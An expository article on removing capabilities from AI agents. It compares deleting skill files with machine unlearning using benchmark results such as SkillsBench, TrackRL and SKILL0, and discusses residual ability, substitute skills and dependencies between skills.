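# Deleting skill files and machine unlearning as ways to remove capabilities from AI agents

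## Two places an agent's capability can be stored

An AI agent is a language model combined with a harness, the software that gives the model tools and files and runs its actions. Some of the agent's capability comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some also comes from text that the harness gives the model while it works. A common form of this text is the skill file, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference material, that the agent loads when a task needs it.

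Operators sometimes want to remove an ability from an agent, for example because a firm has replaced the procedure or because the ability may be dangerous in the wrong hands. Skill-file deletion removes the file from everywhere the harness can find it and leaves the weights unchanged. Machine unlearning changes a trained model's weights to remove chosen knowledge or behavior while keeping the rest. Each method can remove only what is stored in the place it changes, so the choice of method depends on where the ability is stored.

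### How an agent finds and follows a skill file

The usual format for skills comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a directory with a file named SKILL.md, which contains a name and a short description, followed by the instructions. Anthropic compares building a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. In December 2025 it released the format as an open standard so that agents on different platforms can use the same folder.

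An agent loads a skill in stages. According to the implementation guide on the Agent Skills standard's website, the harness scans for skill folders when a session starts, usually in the current project and the user's home directory. It then gives the model a catalog of names and descriptions, which takes about 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a request seems to match a description, the model opens the full SKILL.md, and the text enters its context, the running input it uses to produce each next step. The model loads other documents in the folder only if the instructions refer to them, and a script can run without its text entering the context. None of this changes the model's weights, and a new session starts again from the catalog.

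Deleting one copy of a skill may not stop an agent from using it. A project copy overrides a user copy of the same name, so deleting the project copy may only reactivate the user copy. Different agent programs scan the same shared directories, and an administrator can deploy skills across a whole organization, so a search of one folder may well miss copies. The guide also allows a harness to keep a skill's text in memory from the start of a session, and it advises harnesses to keep loaded skill text when they trim old messages. An agent that has already opened the file can therefore keep following it after it is deleted from disk.

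### What the file holds and what the weights hold

Suppose an agent prepares tax returns in an accounting firm's own format. Its weights give it the general ability to read a payslip, tell a deduction from a credit, and add up the columns. The skill file supplies the firm's procedure, such as the order of its worksheets, its rounding rule, when a partner must review the draft, and perhaps a script that fills in the firm's template. The agent also needs access to the client's documents and an account on the tax authority's filing system, which neither the weights nor the file provides.

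If the skill file is deleted, the agent will probably still produce a tax return, perhaps a correct one, in some generic layout. Revoking the account stops the agent from submitting the return but not from preparing it. Deleting the file is therefore enough for a firm that only wanted to retire last year's format, but it achieves almost nothing for a regulator who wanted the agent to stop doing tax work.

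Anthropic's own example, its PDF skill, shows a similar division. Claude could already interpret PDF files, but its ability to manipulate them, such as by filling in forms, was limited. The skill adds a guide to form-filling and a Python script that extracts a form's fields.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a structured review of the field, defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy (the steps to take), T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface through which the agent calls it. It distinguishes a skill, which encodes how to act, from a tool, which is a single operation with a fixed interface, and from an episodic memory, which records what happened. Deleting a skill file removes the written version of all four parts, but the model may still be able to improvise a substitute for π, whose quality will vary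 by task.

Nothing in a model's weights corresponds to the skill folder, so nobody can open them and find the paragraph on depreciation. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary language models as spreading facts and linguistic patterns over billions of parameters in an entangled form, which makes any one item hard to inspect or change.

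Training can also transfer a skill file's guidance into the weights, which is called internalization. Once this has worked, the agent can perform without the file, so deleting the file no longer removes the ability. But abilities acquired this way can be fragile. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) reports that performance on earlier internalized skills can fall to zero within a few optimization steps once training moves to a new family of skills, even though that training isn't intended to remove them.

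### What unlearning optimizes

Unlearning starts with two sets of examples. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. TOFU, a standard benchmark, consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs on 200 fictitious authors. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses TOFU's 5% setting, in which 200 questions form the forget set and the other 3,800 form the retain set.

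Most methods then look for new weights θ that make a combined loss small:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

The forget loss is low when the model no longer gives the unwanted answers. The retain loss is low when the model still does well on the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain loss counts. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective in essentially this form, with an optional term that penalizes distance from the original weights.

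The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so minimizing it raises the model's error on the forget set. Practitioners call this gradient ascent. The error has no upper limit, and continuing to raise it can damage the model's general ability to produce text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the increase in error by giving each example less weight as the probability of its unwanted answer falls further below its original value.

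The choice of λ also matters. Xu and colleagues recount that in NPO experiments on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, raising this retain weight at first improved both forgetting and retained performance, but raising it further made forgetting worse.

For the tax agent, the forget set might contain worked tax returns, and the retain set might cover bookkeeping, payroll and general arithmetic. The objective directly protects only what the retain set covers, so the model could also lose its ability to handle customs duties if the set omits them.

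### Deleting a record, suppressing an output, removing an ability

Deleting a record removes a stored item, such as a skill file or a memory entry. Suppressing an output blocks an answer but may leave whatever produced it in place. Removing an ability means that the agent can no longer do the task, even when someone tries hard to make it. Demonstrating one of these outcomes does not establish another. For example, an agent that refuses tax questions but answers them when they are reworded has undergone suppression. Withdrawing the agent's account with the tax authority would instead remove its permission to use a tool, which Xu and colleagues also distinguish from the ability to use it.

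Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the literature on language models blurs the distinctions between these outcomes by calling them all unlearning. They would reserve the term for methods which guarantee that the updated model is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch on the training data without the forget set, the examples to be removed. They would use other names for refusal training and the editing of individual facts. Most researchers use the word more loosely, partly because someone who wants to remove a hazardous capability usually cannot list the training examples that produced it.

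Still, their stricter definition shows a weakness in common tests. If a test only counts failures on the forget set, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. A model that never saw the forget set would score worse, because it would still answer some questions partly right from general knowledge, so zero accuracy is often the wrong target.

The definition also applies to abilities that generalize beyond the training examples. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorized mathematical reasoning traces that later can no longer answer the questions in that dataset but still solves hard mathematics in general. Whether the removal failed depends on whether a model trained without the traces could also solve hard mathematics. That comparison model is the never-had reference. For deletion, an agent that never received a given skill file can serve as the reference.

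### Four standards and two measurements

Precision is how closely the set of abilities actually removed matches the set someone meant to remove. Collateral damage is loss of performance on tasks that should have stayed unaffected. The two overlap, but precision also suffers when a method removes too little. Lin and colleagues give a plain instance of damage: NPO lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the forget set from 49.8% to 27.0%, and its score on the retain set fell from 50.2% to 34.4%. (The scores measure word overlap with the reference answers.)

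Cost includes computing time and human labor, such as tracing every copy of a file or assembling the forget and retain sets. Verification means showing that the ability is gone. An administrator can check for a file by inspecting the directories, but an empty directory proves only that the file is missing. Weights have no entry to look up, so verification relies mostly on tests of behavior, for which Xu and colleagues use a more detailed set of six evidence dimensions.

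Two quantities make the cases easier to compare. For deletion, the residual share is

residual share = success without the file ÷ success with the file

If the tax agent completes 80% of returns to the firm's standard with its skill file and 60% without, the residual share is 0.75.

This ratio can mislead when both scores are low. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without skills from a public library. They used a separate model to write tasks from each skill, and scored only the points that depended on information in the skill. In some cases their main test model, Qwen3.6-27B, did badly both ways, with mean scores of 0.10 without the skill and 0.18 with it. Neither the weights nor the file supplied the ability in these cases, but the ratio of the means, 0.56, suggests that more than half of it was in the weights. Subtracting the scores does not help,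 because the difference is zero both for the 18 skills in the library that scored zero both ways and for the 82 that scored perfectly both ways.

A high score without the file can also mislead, because the task may never have required the file. Wang and colleagues checked whether the same skill helped at least one other model on the same task. It did not for nearly half of the tasks on which the main model scored 0.8 or more without the file. The residual share is therefore informative only alongside both raw scores, and only on tasks where the file has been shown to help some model.

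The second quantity applies to both methods:

excess = success after removal − success of the never-had reference

Suppose a fresh copy of the tax agent that never had the skill file also completes 60% of returns. The excess is then zero, although the residual share is 0.75. The deletion has removed everything the file contributed, but the agent still completes three quarters as many returns as it did before. A positive excess after deletion would suggest a residual carrier, which is leftover material, such as a transcript or cached copy, from which the agent can recover the procedure.

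For unlearning, the reference is a model trained without the forget set, which often takes too much compute to produce. With unlearning, the excess can also be negative. For example, a model that has learned to refuse anything about tax does worse than one that never saw the firm's tax returns, and this shortfall is a kind of collateral damage.

### Procedures in one literature, facts in the other

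Research on skill files deals with procedures. *OBLIVION* (2026), a study of skill revocation in deployed agents, looks for what remains of a revoked skill in helper scripts, memory entries, registry records and traces of earlier tasks. Unlearning research has mostly dealt with facts, though some of it targets hazardous knowledge or the learned use of tools. Removal is easier to score for facts than for procedures, because a question about a fictitious author has a reference answer, whereas an agent can complete a tax return in many ways and may work out a missing step itself.

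As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have removed the same skill from the same agent both ways, though a few come close. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to look facts up in an external database, and they excluded the retrieved values from the training loss to discourage the models from memorizing them. To make a model forget, they deleted the relevant TOFU entries from the database, with no further training. The result did not differ significantly from a model that had never had the facts (p > 0.05), and general performance held up, while the unlearning method NPO damaged retained knowledge. But they tested deletion on a model designed to keep facts out of its weights and NPO on a conventional one. *Co-LMLM* (2026) uses models of the same size, 360 million parameters each, but it still compares two different models.

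Deletion is not always complete, even in models of this design. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) examined 12,228 deletions across thirteen databases, with the same model throughout. They measured a residual of 0.7% on the database released with the original model and 13.6% on the most adversarial variant they built. The outcome therefore depends partly on how the database is organized, including which other entries are close to the deleted one.

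*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of memory deletion and weight changes, combining both in a single agent. According to Xu and colleagues, its ablations compare the combined method with versions that change only the parameters or only the memory. That is the right design, but the target is medical question-and-answer material, and no skill file is involved. Lin and colleagues also test whole agents, with memory and a search tool attached, but every unlearning method they try acts on the weights. They never test deleting stored entries as an alternative.

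Any comparison of the two methods therefore has to draw on separate experiments with different models, targets and tests. If deletion looks cleaner than unlearning, the cause may be the method, or it may be that an in-house procedure was easier to separate from the agent's other capabilities than a body of knowledge was.

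## What agents can still do when their skill files are taken away

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 87 tasks to measure how much skill files help an agent. Every agent attempts each task with and without the relevant files, so the results also show what happens when the files are deleted. On average, the agents kept about two thirds of their success without the files, but the loss ranged from nothing on some tasks to nearly everything on others.

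### The same task with and without the files

The tasks come from eight fields, including finance, natural science and cybersecurity, and most would take a human specialist more than an hour. Each run starts in a fresh container, an isolated computing environment that the test software destroys afterwards. The container either includes or omits a folder of skill files that people wrote for that kind of work, but the agent gets the same instruction and data either way. A script checks the output against fixed rules and records a pass or a fail, so the score doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

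Li and colleagues tested 18 model-harness pairings, running each three times per task in each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs. In the June 2026 version of the results, the agents passed 50.5% of runs with the skill files and 33.9% without them. The residual share is 33.9 ÷ 50.5, or about 0.67.

The agent in the second condition never had the files, so its score is the reference for an agent without them, and the excess over that reference is zero by design. A deployed agent could score differently after a deletion if copies of the files remain, or if its model was trained with the skill in place, as in the TrackRL experiments.

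The residual share varies a good deal between fields and between models:

| Group of runs in SkillsBench | Passed with files | Passed without | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 87 tasks | 50.5% | 33.9% | 0.67 |
| Media and content production (5 tasks) | 47.4% | 23.3% | 0.49 |
| Cybersecurity (7 tasks) | 48.4% | 29.5% | 0.61 |
| Mathematics and operations research (8 tasks) | 55.4% | 45.7% | 0.82 |
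| GLM 5.1, all tasks | 58.4% | 32.7% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, all tasks | 48.2% | 41.1% | 0.85 |

The cybersecurity row is the most relevant to removing hazardous abilities by deleting files. It suggests that agents would keep about three fifths of their success, but it covers only seven tasks. On one intrusion-detection task in the benchmark, the pass rate was 81.5% with the files and zero without them. A change that large in one of seven tasks moves the cybersecurity average by nearly 12 points.

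Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in the same harness, OpenHands. GLM led by about 10 points with the skill files but trailed by more than 8 without them. Deleting the same files can therefore reduce one agent's performance much more than another's, so an operator has to measure the loss on the agent in use.

Results vary even more across individual tasks. On a task about replaying a cache, agents passed 94.4% of runs with the skill and 1.9% without it. Agents did better without the files on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues read paired records of such runs and found that the skill had often led the agent to use a heavier method than the task needed, or had replaced a better approach the agent would otherwise have taken. The largest of these reversals is only 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so some may be due to chance.

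### How far the two-thirds figure carries

Ordinary skills probably matter less than the ones in SkillsBench. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks for the benchmark if the skill files made no measurable difference, which lowers the residual share. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, also object that some of the skills come close to a solution guide. In their example, one task is to find which measuring stations had flooding days, and its three skills specify the data service to call, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Li and colleagues screened out skills that contained a task's expected outputs or exact commands, but a skill can pass that screen and still fit its task very closely.

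Most of the tasks also come with more than one skill, so the no-skill condition usually removes several at once. The 23 tasks with a single skill are closer to deleting one file. Their pass rate was 50.2% with the skill and 32.2% without it, a residual share of 0.64, so removing several skills together doesn't seem to explain much of the result.

Agents don't always open the skill files they have, which makes deleting those files seem to reduce performance less than it does. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the skills for 84 of the tasks, it opened at least one skill in only 62% of runs. It passed 51.2% of runs when it could choose which skills to load, 55.4% when told to load them all, and 35.4% when it had none. The residual share, which is the pass rate without skills divided by the pass rate with them, is therefore 0.69 when the model chose what to load and 0.64 when it was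 told to load everything.

Some of the measured loss may not be a loss of ability. Wang, Yao and colleagues, whose *Beyond Gain* study also deleted skills from SkillsBench tasks, excluded two tasks because their tests rewarded following the skill's procedure. A travel-planning test required calls to functions that the skill supplied, so an agent that met 10 of 11 requirements without calling them scored zero. In the other task, an agent that correctly counted the coins in a video failed if it had not sampled the frames as the skill did. Including both tasks would have changed each of the study's estimates by at most 0.02 points, so the problem appears to be rare in this benchmark. It could be common in a firm's own tests, which often check whether the agent followed the firm's procedure.

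### Which parts of a skill an agent cannot replace

A capable model would check the totals without being told, so a reminder to do so would add little to the tax agent's skill file. But no model could guess the firm's rounding rule. If skills generally work this way, how much an agent loses when its skill file is deleted should depend on how much of the file the model would not have come up with itself.

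Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had six models rewrite expert skills thirty times in a row. The models were told to find problems and improve the text, but they could not test their changes. Each model then ran as an agent with its own rewrites. The average pass rate on SkillsBench was 40.2% before any rewriting. It was 7.1 points lower after the first rewrite and 14.6 points lower after the thirtieth, at 25.7%. The rewriting acted like a slow, unintended deletion, but checking the directory would not have revealed a problem because the files were still there.

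To see what the rewriting had removed, they split each original skill into items such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code. They also asked each model to write ten skills from a one-sentence description of the topic, without seeing the expert's version. If an item appeared in none of the ten, they counted it as outside the model's prior (what the model supplies unprompted). A language model judged whether each item survived the rewriting with its full meaning. Across three benchmarks, 23.1% of the items outside the prior survived thirty rewrites, compared with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten self-written skills.

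Guo and colleagues then restored the lost items in groups. On SkillsBench, restoring the items outside the prior recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points lost. Restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4, and restoring everything recovered 10.2. The group outside the prior may have contained more text, since rewriting removes more of what lies outside the prior. But adding the remaining items to that group raised the score by only 1.4 points, so the amount of text can't explain much of the result.

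The models also answered LogicBench, a set of logic questions, without any skill, which provides a baseline for measuring the loss. Accuracy was 86.2% with the original skills and 71.4% after thirty rewrites, the same as with no skill. Restoring the items outside the prior raised it to 80.4%, and restoring everything raised it only to 80.6%. That is still well below the original accuracy, so the restored skills were not the same as the originals. Items may have returned to the wrong places, or the rewrites may have added harmful text.

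The SkillsBench results fit this account. Without skill files, agents lost relatively little performance in mathematics and software engineering, which are common in training data, and more in natural science, where the residual share was 0.59. Li and colleagues found that the skills for the ten tasks that benefited most contained scripts with tested default settings, notes on the quirks of particular data sources, and exact file formats.

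Before deleting a skill file, an operator could apply the same idea by having the model write several versions of the skill from its topic and checking which items in the file appear in none of them. Guo and colleagues did not test whether this predicts the loss from deleting an individual skill. SkillsBench contributors drew some skills from public repositories. A model may have seen those skills during training, so its score without the file could still partly reflect the file's content.

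### Whether the agent can write or find a substitute

An agent that has lost a skill might write a new one. Li and colleagues tested this with three models. In one session, an agent wrote skills for a task without solving it. In the next, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills. All three models did worse than with no skills. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 43.0% to 34.9%, GPT-5.5's from 46.8% to 35.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 36.0% to 24.5%.

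These figures don't clearly show that the models lacked the knowledge. In 10 of 12 audited runs with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the second agent never listed, read or mentioned the new skills, so their content can't have caused its failures. In one of the Claude runs, the agent used up the session writing the skill before it had produced an answer. Other skills presented wrong information as certain. One gave millimeters as the unit of a 3D scan, and the resulting conversion error made the mass wrong by a factor of a thousand, though Li and colleagues later changed that task's checker to also accept the millimeter reading.

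Letting the agent test its drafts changes the result considerably. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent study the records of failed runs, revise the skill, score the revision on the task and send it to a separate reviewer. The agent could try up to four candidates per skill. The instructions for this process had already gone through the same kind of revision. With GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks, the pass rate was 60.7% with the resulting skills, 56.4% with human-written skills and 45.5% with no skills.

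Much of the gain came from 19 tasks that the agent could not solve either alone or with the human-written skills, so the result is weak evidence that the agent can more than replace what a deletion takes away. The optimized skills reached 30.5% on those tasks, which contributes about 7 of the 60.7 points. On the other 64 tasks, the pass rate works out to roughly 70% for the optimized skills and 73% for the human-written ones.

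The tasks that matter most for deletion are those that agents could solve only with the human-written skills. Among those with a pass rate of at least 40%, the optimized skills reached 29.2%, so the optimizer restored some of the lost ability. It restored none on the small set of cybersecurity tasks, where the optimized skills reached 51.4%, the same as with no skill, compared with 68.6% for the human-written skills.

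The process also used an average of 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens per skill, and it needs an automatic score to work from. An agent that cannot check its work against such a score is closer to Li and colleagues' self-taught agents. An operator who wants a deletion to last therefore needs to know whether the agent can write and test new skills.

An agent may also find a similar skill that someone else has published. Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and let agents search them, keeping the five that looked most useful for each task. With the original SkillsBench skills removed from the collection, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 38.4% of runs, 3.0 percentage points more than with no skills. This was about a fifth of the gain from the original skills. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 scored slightly lower than they had with no skills, perhaps because they followed advice that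 didn't fit the task.

The researchers then let Claude attempt each task and combine the skills it had found into a better one. This didn't help when the collection lacked the original skills, and Claude's pass rate was 37.9%. When the collection included them, combining skills this way raised the pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%, which is about four fifths of the way from Claude's rate with no skills to its rate with the full set. Deleting a local skill file may therefore achieve little if the agent can still find a public copy.

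### Damage to tasks that should have stayed the same

SkillsBench was not designed to measure how deleting a skill affects other tasks, and it provides little evidence about this. Each task comes with its own skill files, and only a few skills are used in more than one task, so removing one task's files rarely affects another. Deployed agents, however, often use one shared library, so deleting a skill because of its effect on one kind of task can change the agent's performance on others.

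Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, measured such effects in libraries of short written rules that agents had drawn from earlier tasks. These rules are smaller than skill files and go straight into the prompt, but the method would apply to files too. The researchers gave the agent a random selection of rules, including each one with a probability of 0.4, and ran it on 15 development tasks. They did this with 12 selections, or 180 runs per model. The results fill an attribution matrix, a grid with a row for each rule and a column for each task:

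C[j, i] = success on task i with rule j present − success on task i with rule j absent

A positive entry means the rule helped on that task, so deleting the rule should lower performance there. A row's average is the rule's overall effect, and the difference between its highest and lowest entries shows how much that effect varies from task to task.

Deleting a rule can leave an agent's average success rate unchanged while making it worse at some tasks. Suppose, for example, that the tax agent has a rule to reconcile every return with last year's accounts. It completes 70% of business returns correctly with the rule and 50% without it. On simple wage returns the rule wastes effort, and the agent completes 50% correctly with it and 70% without it. If half the returns are of each kind, the agent completes 60% correctly with or without the rule. But for every 100 returns, deleting the rule would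 give the firm 10 more correct wage returns and 10 fewer correct business returns, and the business returns may be the ones it cares about.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues found a rule that helped on some tasks and hurt on others. It told the agent to check that names in a note matched unique contacts before requesting a payment. Its measured effect was +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses, where ambiguous names occurred, and −0.67 on tasks within a single app, where the check was irrelevant. Its average effect was −0.03.

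Their system, ASSAY, uses the matrix to change the library in a fixed order:

- **Split:** For a rule whose effect varies widely, a language model writes two versions that state when each applies. The system keeps them only if the agent does at least as well on the development tasks as before.
- **Retire:** The system deletes rules whose average effect is close to zero.
- **Merge:** Where several rules are nearly identical, it keeps the one with the highest average.

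ASSAY has to split rules before retiring any, because otherwise the payment rule would be marked for deletion based on its average. After these permanent changes, ASSAY also hides rules temporarily. For each new task, it uses the most similar development tasks to identify rules that seem likely to do harm, and leaves them out unless too few rules would remain.

On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, all seven models tested did better with ASSAY than with no rules. On the harder of AppWorld's two test sets, GPT-5.1 passed 52.5% of tasks with no rules, 49.9% with an earlier method's library, and 66.4% with ASSAY. Two of the models gained nothing on a customer-service benchmark.

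Permanent changes to the rules (splitting, retiring and merging them) produced only a small part of the improvement. On the easier AppWorld set, GPT-5.1 gained 15.5 points over the agent with no rules. About 6.0 of those points came from five general templates that the researchers had written by hand, 2.0 from the permanent changes, and 7.5 from hiding rules task by task. If a skill's only problem is that it interferes with some tasks, withholding it on those tasks may therefore be better than deleting it. Withholding is not enough when the skill itself is dangerous, because the file stays in the library.

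The individual entries in the matrix may be unreliable, because each rule was present in only about five of the 12 selections and the standard deviation of an entry can be as high as 0.29. At that noise level, a rule with no effect on any task would still typically show a gap of about 1.0 between the best and worst of its 15 entries. The researchers' threshold for calling a rule's effect variable is a gap of 0.40, and more than 90% of GPT-5.1's 103 rules passed it. They acknowledge that their test of single entries had too little statistical power.

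The better evidence is that hiding the rules with the most positive scores, rather than the most negative, lowered performance by 4.7 points. The matrix therefore contains some real information, even if the 90% figure is unreliable. However, it measures each rule's effect when most of the others are absent. If two rules do the same job, each looks useful on its own, but deleting one from the full library may change nothing.

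Deleting skills can also improve performance on tasks the deletion was not meant to affect. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, adding irrelevant skills alongside the right ones lowered Claude's pass rate from 51.2% to 43.5%. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports that, for agents that write and revise machine-learning code, deleting the skills the model repeatedly passed over produced an average improvement of 4.1%, the largest of any library-management method compared. But a skill that an agent seldom selects may still be essential for the rare task that needs it, and an average would also hide that loss.

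### Skills that rely on other skills

A skill's instructions can tell the agent to use a second skill, so deleting the second may break the first. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.43 million public skills and found that 8.92%, or roughly 128,000, depended on other skills. The format has no standard way to declare a dependency, so the researchers had to write a program to find the evidence, which may be in the file's header, the instructions or a script.

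Among skills with dependencies, 30.41% belonged to clusters of linked skills, which often joined the stages of a single workflow. If the tax agent has separate skills for importing payslips, preparing a return and arranging its review, deleting the import skill could stop the other two from working as intended. Names are a poor guide to what would break, since 58.73% of the skills shared a name with at least one other. After a deletion, an instruction to use a skill by name might lead the agent to a different skill with that name. Jia and colleagues recommend that every skill list its dependencies in a standard form, which would let an operator see the likely damage before deleting anything.

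*SkillDAG* (2026), a method for choosing among large numbers of skills, defines skill A as dependent on skill B if removing B measurably lowers A's success rate. It also includes the rule that if A depends on B and B depends on C, then A depends on C. This rule holds when each skill is strictly necessary for the next, but not always when the effects are partial. If removing C eliminates 10% of B's successes and removing B eliminates 10% of A's, removing C might eliminate only about 1% of A's, which few tests would detect.

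*SkillDAG* also has a category for skills that can replace each other. Deleting one of these may do no damage, but it may not remove the ability either, because the agent can use the substitute. To remove the ability without harming other tasks, an operator has to find both the skill's substitutes and the skills that depend on it.

Neither search is reliable yet. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), which maps the links between skills in a library, found no links for 59 of the 200 skills in one collection. Some of those skills may be independent, and others may be documented too thinly for the map to show their links. Nobody has labeled the prerequisites among SkillsBench skills by hand, so the share of links that the map misses is unknown. A skill with no recorded links may still have dependents, and the operator can only find out by running the neighboring tasks before and after the deletion.

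## Deleting a skill the model was trained with

The SkillsBench experiments gave skill files to models that had already been trained. Developers can also use skills during training, and the effect of deleting them later then depends on how the model was trained. Some models trained this way do almost as well without their skills, while others do worse than a model that never had any.

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026) show both outcomes in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating a potato and putting it in the fridge. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful behavior more likely. Their method, TrackRL, starts with an empty skill library.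 When attempts fail, a second model, called the reflection model, reads the records and writes new skills. Each skill has a title, a sentence or two of advice and a note on when to use it, so it is much shorter than a typical SKILL.md folder.

### Withholding skills at random

At each training step, the model attempts 16 tasks eight times each. For each attempt, TrackRL selects a few relevant skills, then independently gives or withholds each one with equal probability. The eight attempts at a task use the same model, so task difficulty can't explain a difference in success between attempts with and without a skill. Choosing independently also prevents a useless skill from getting credit for the effect of a good one that usually appears with it.

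TrackRL calculates two quantities from these attempts. Utility is the success gained from having the skill, and mastery is the rate of success when the skill is withheld. If n⁺ attempts in a group receive the skill and c⁺ of them succeed, while n⁻ attempts go without it and c⁻ of those succeed, then

d = c⁺/n⁺ − c⁻/n⁻

w = n⁺n⁻ / (n⁺ + n⁻)

utility = sum of (w × d) ÷ sum of w, over all groups

mastery = (c⁻ + 1) / (n⁻ + 2), with c⁻ and n⁻ added up over all groups

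The weight w is larger for groups that split more evenly. Evidence also loses 2% of its weight at each training step, because the model keeps changing.

Suppose that in one group the model succeeds in three of four attempts with a skill and two of four without it, so d is 0.25 and w is 2. In a second group, it succeeds in one of two attempts with the skill and three of six without it, so d is 0 and w is 1.5. The utility is then 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. Across both groups, the model succeeds in five of ten attempts without the skill, so its mastery is 6/12, or 0.5.

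Mastery shows whether a skill with zero utility is worthless or no longer needed, but only if the skill covers a whole task. If it covers a single step, the model may succeed without it only because the step didn't matter or because the model made up for it later.

### The skill retired at step 39

TrackRL retires a skill, deleting it as no longer needed, when three conditions are met. The skill must have at least ten group comparisons and a utility of zero or less. Its mastery minus two standard errors must be at least 0.5 and at least the model's success rate on that type of task without any whole-task skills. Separate rules delete harmful skills and, when the library is too full, tested skills that bring no benefit.

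Zhu and colleagues trace one case in which TrackRL retired a skill at step 39 of 160. The skill's mastery had risen to 0.97 from 0.5, the starting value for every skill. Under the formula, that rise takes the equivalent of about 30 successful attempts in a row without the skill. Deleting the skill's text at that point probably took no ability away from the model.

The model may have learned the task from the rewards alone rather than from the skill, since the skill's utility stayed at zero throughout. This clearly happened elsewhere in ALFWorld, on tasks that involve two objects. The skills for those tasks had no measurable utility, yet the model's success without them rose from 16% to 39%. Either way, the ability is now in the weights, which matters more than its origin to someone who wants to remove it.

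TrackRL retired only 14 skills in this run and deleted 497 for other reasons, mostly to limit the size of the library. In another run, which started from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, it retired 33 skills, about a third of the whole-task skills that had ever been active.

### The same deletion after different training

After training, Zhu and colleagues tested each model with its full skill library and with no skills. The results below are for tasks in room layouts the model had seen in training, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the reflection model. SkillRL is an earlier training method that adds skills but never removes them. Plain reinforcement learning uses no skills, so its score is the reference for a model that never had them. The last column shows the excess over that score.

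| Training | With skills | Without skills | Residual share | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackRL | 78.1% | 72.7% | 0.93 | +14.1 |
| TrackRL, never removing skills | 71.9% | 53.1% | 0.74 | −5.5 |
| SkillRL | 62.1% | 42.1% | 0.68 | −16.5 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | – | 58.6% | – | 0 |
| Untrained model | – | 19.3% | – | – |

When the library was deleted, the TrackRL model lost 5.4 points, or seven games out of 128, which could be chance. After the same deletion, the version that never removed skills lost 18.8 points, or 24 games, which was a quarter of its successes.

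The positive excess for TrackRL comes from training with skills, which left the model better at the tasks than training without them. The test supplied no skills, so the excess does not come from a leftover copy, and deleting the skills cannot reverse it. One likely reason for the improvement is that skills help the model succeed more often early in training, which gives the algorithm more successes to reinforce.

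SkillRL's negative excess shows the opposite problem. After the deletion, its model did better than the untrained one but much worse than a model trained without skills from the start, apparently because it had learned to rely on the skills. For an operator who only wants to retire an old procedure, this shortfall is an unwanted side effect, and correcting it could require more training.

It is less clear why removing skills during training helps the model do without them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model that keeps every skill may stay reliant on them. But the version that never removed skills still withheld them at random, so practice without them wasn't enough. Retirement is also unlikely to explain much of the difference, since TrackRL retired so few skills. Deleting the many skills with no measured benefit may have mattered more.

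The effect of deletion can also vary by task for the same model. For tasks that require moving a single object, the utility of the TrackRL model's skills fell from 0.09 to 0.04 during training. For tasks that require cleaning an object first, it stayed at 0.10. Deleting the cleaning skills would therefore still somewhat reduce the model's success on those tasks.

### Training that aims to make the file unnecessary

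Internalization is partly a by-product of managing a library in TrackRL, but it is the goal of SKILL0 (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Training on ALFWorld starts with six skill files in the model's context, then allows at most three, then none. Every ten steps, the system tests the model with and without each file on tasks of the matching type. It drops files that no longer help and keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to the current limit.

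A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks without the files and 86.3% with them. A comparable model trained without skills completed 78.2%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the SKILL0 model completed 66.4% of tasks without the files and 64.1% with them, a difference of three tasks out of 128. Deleting the files from these agents would not remove the ability.

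The effect of deleting skill files depends on how they were withdrawn during training. Two versions that kept the limit at six files throughout lost 12.3 and 13.3 points when Lu and colleagues removed the files. A version that lowered the limit on schedule but chose the remaining files at random fell from 76.6% to 62.9%. All these models had trained with the same skill library, so knowing that a skill was present in training isn't enough to predict the effect of deleting it.

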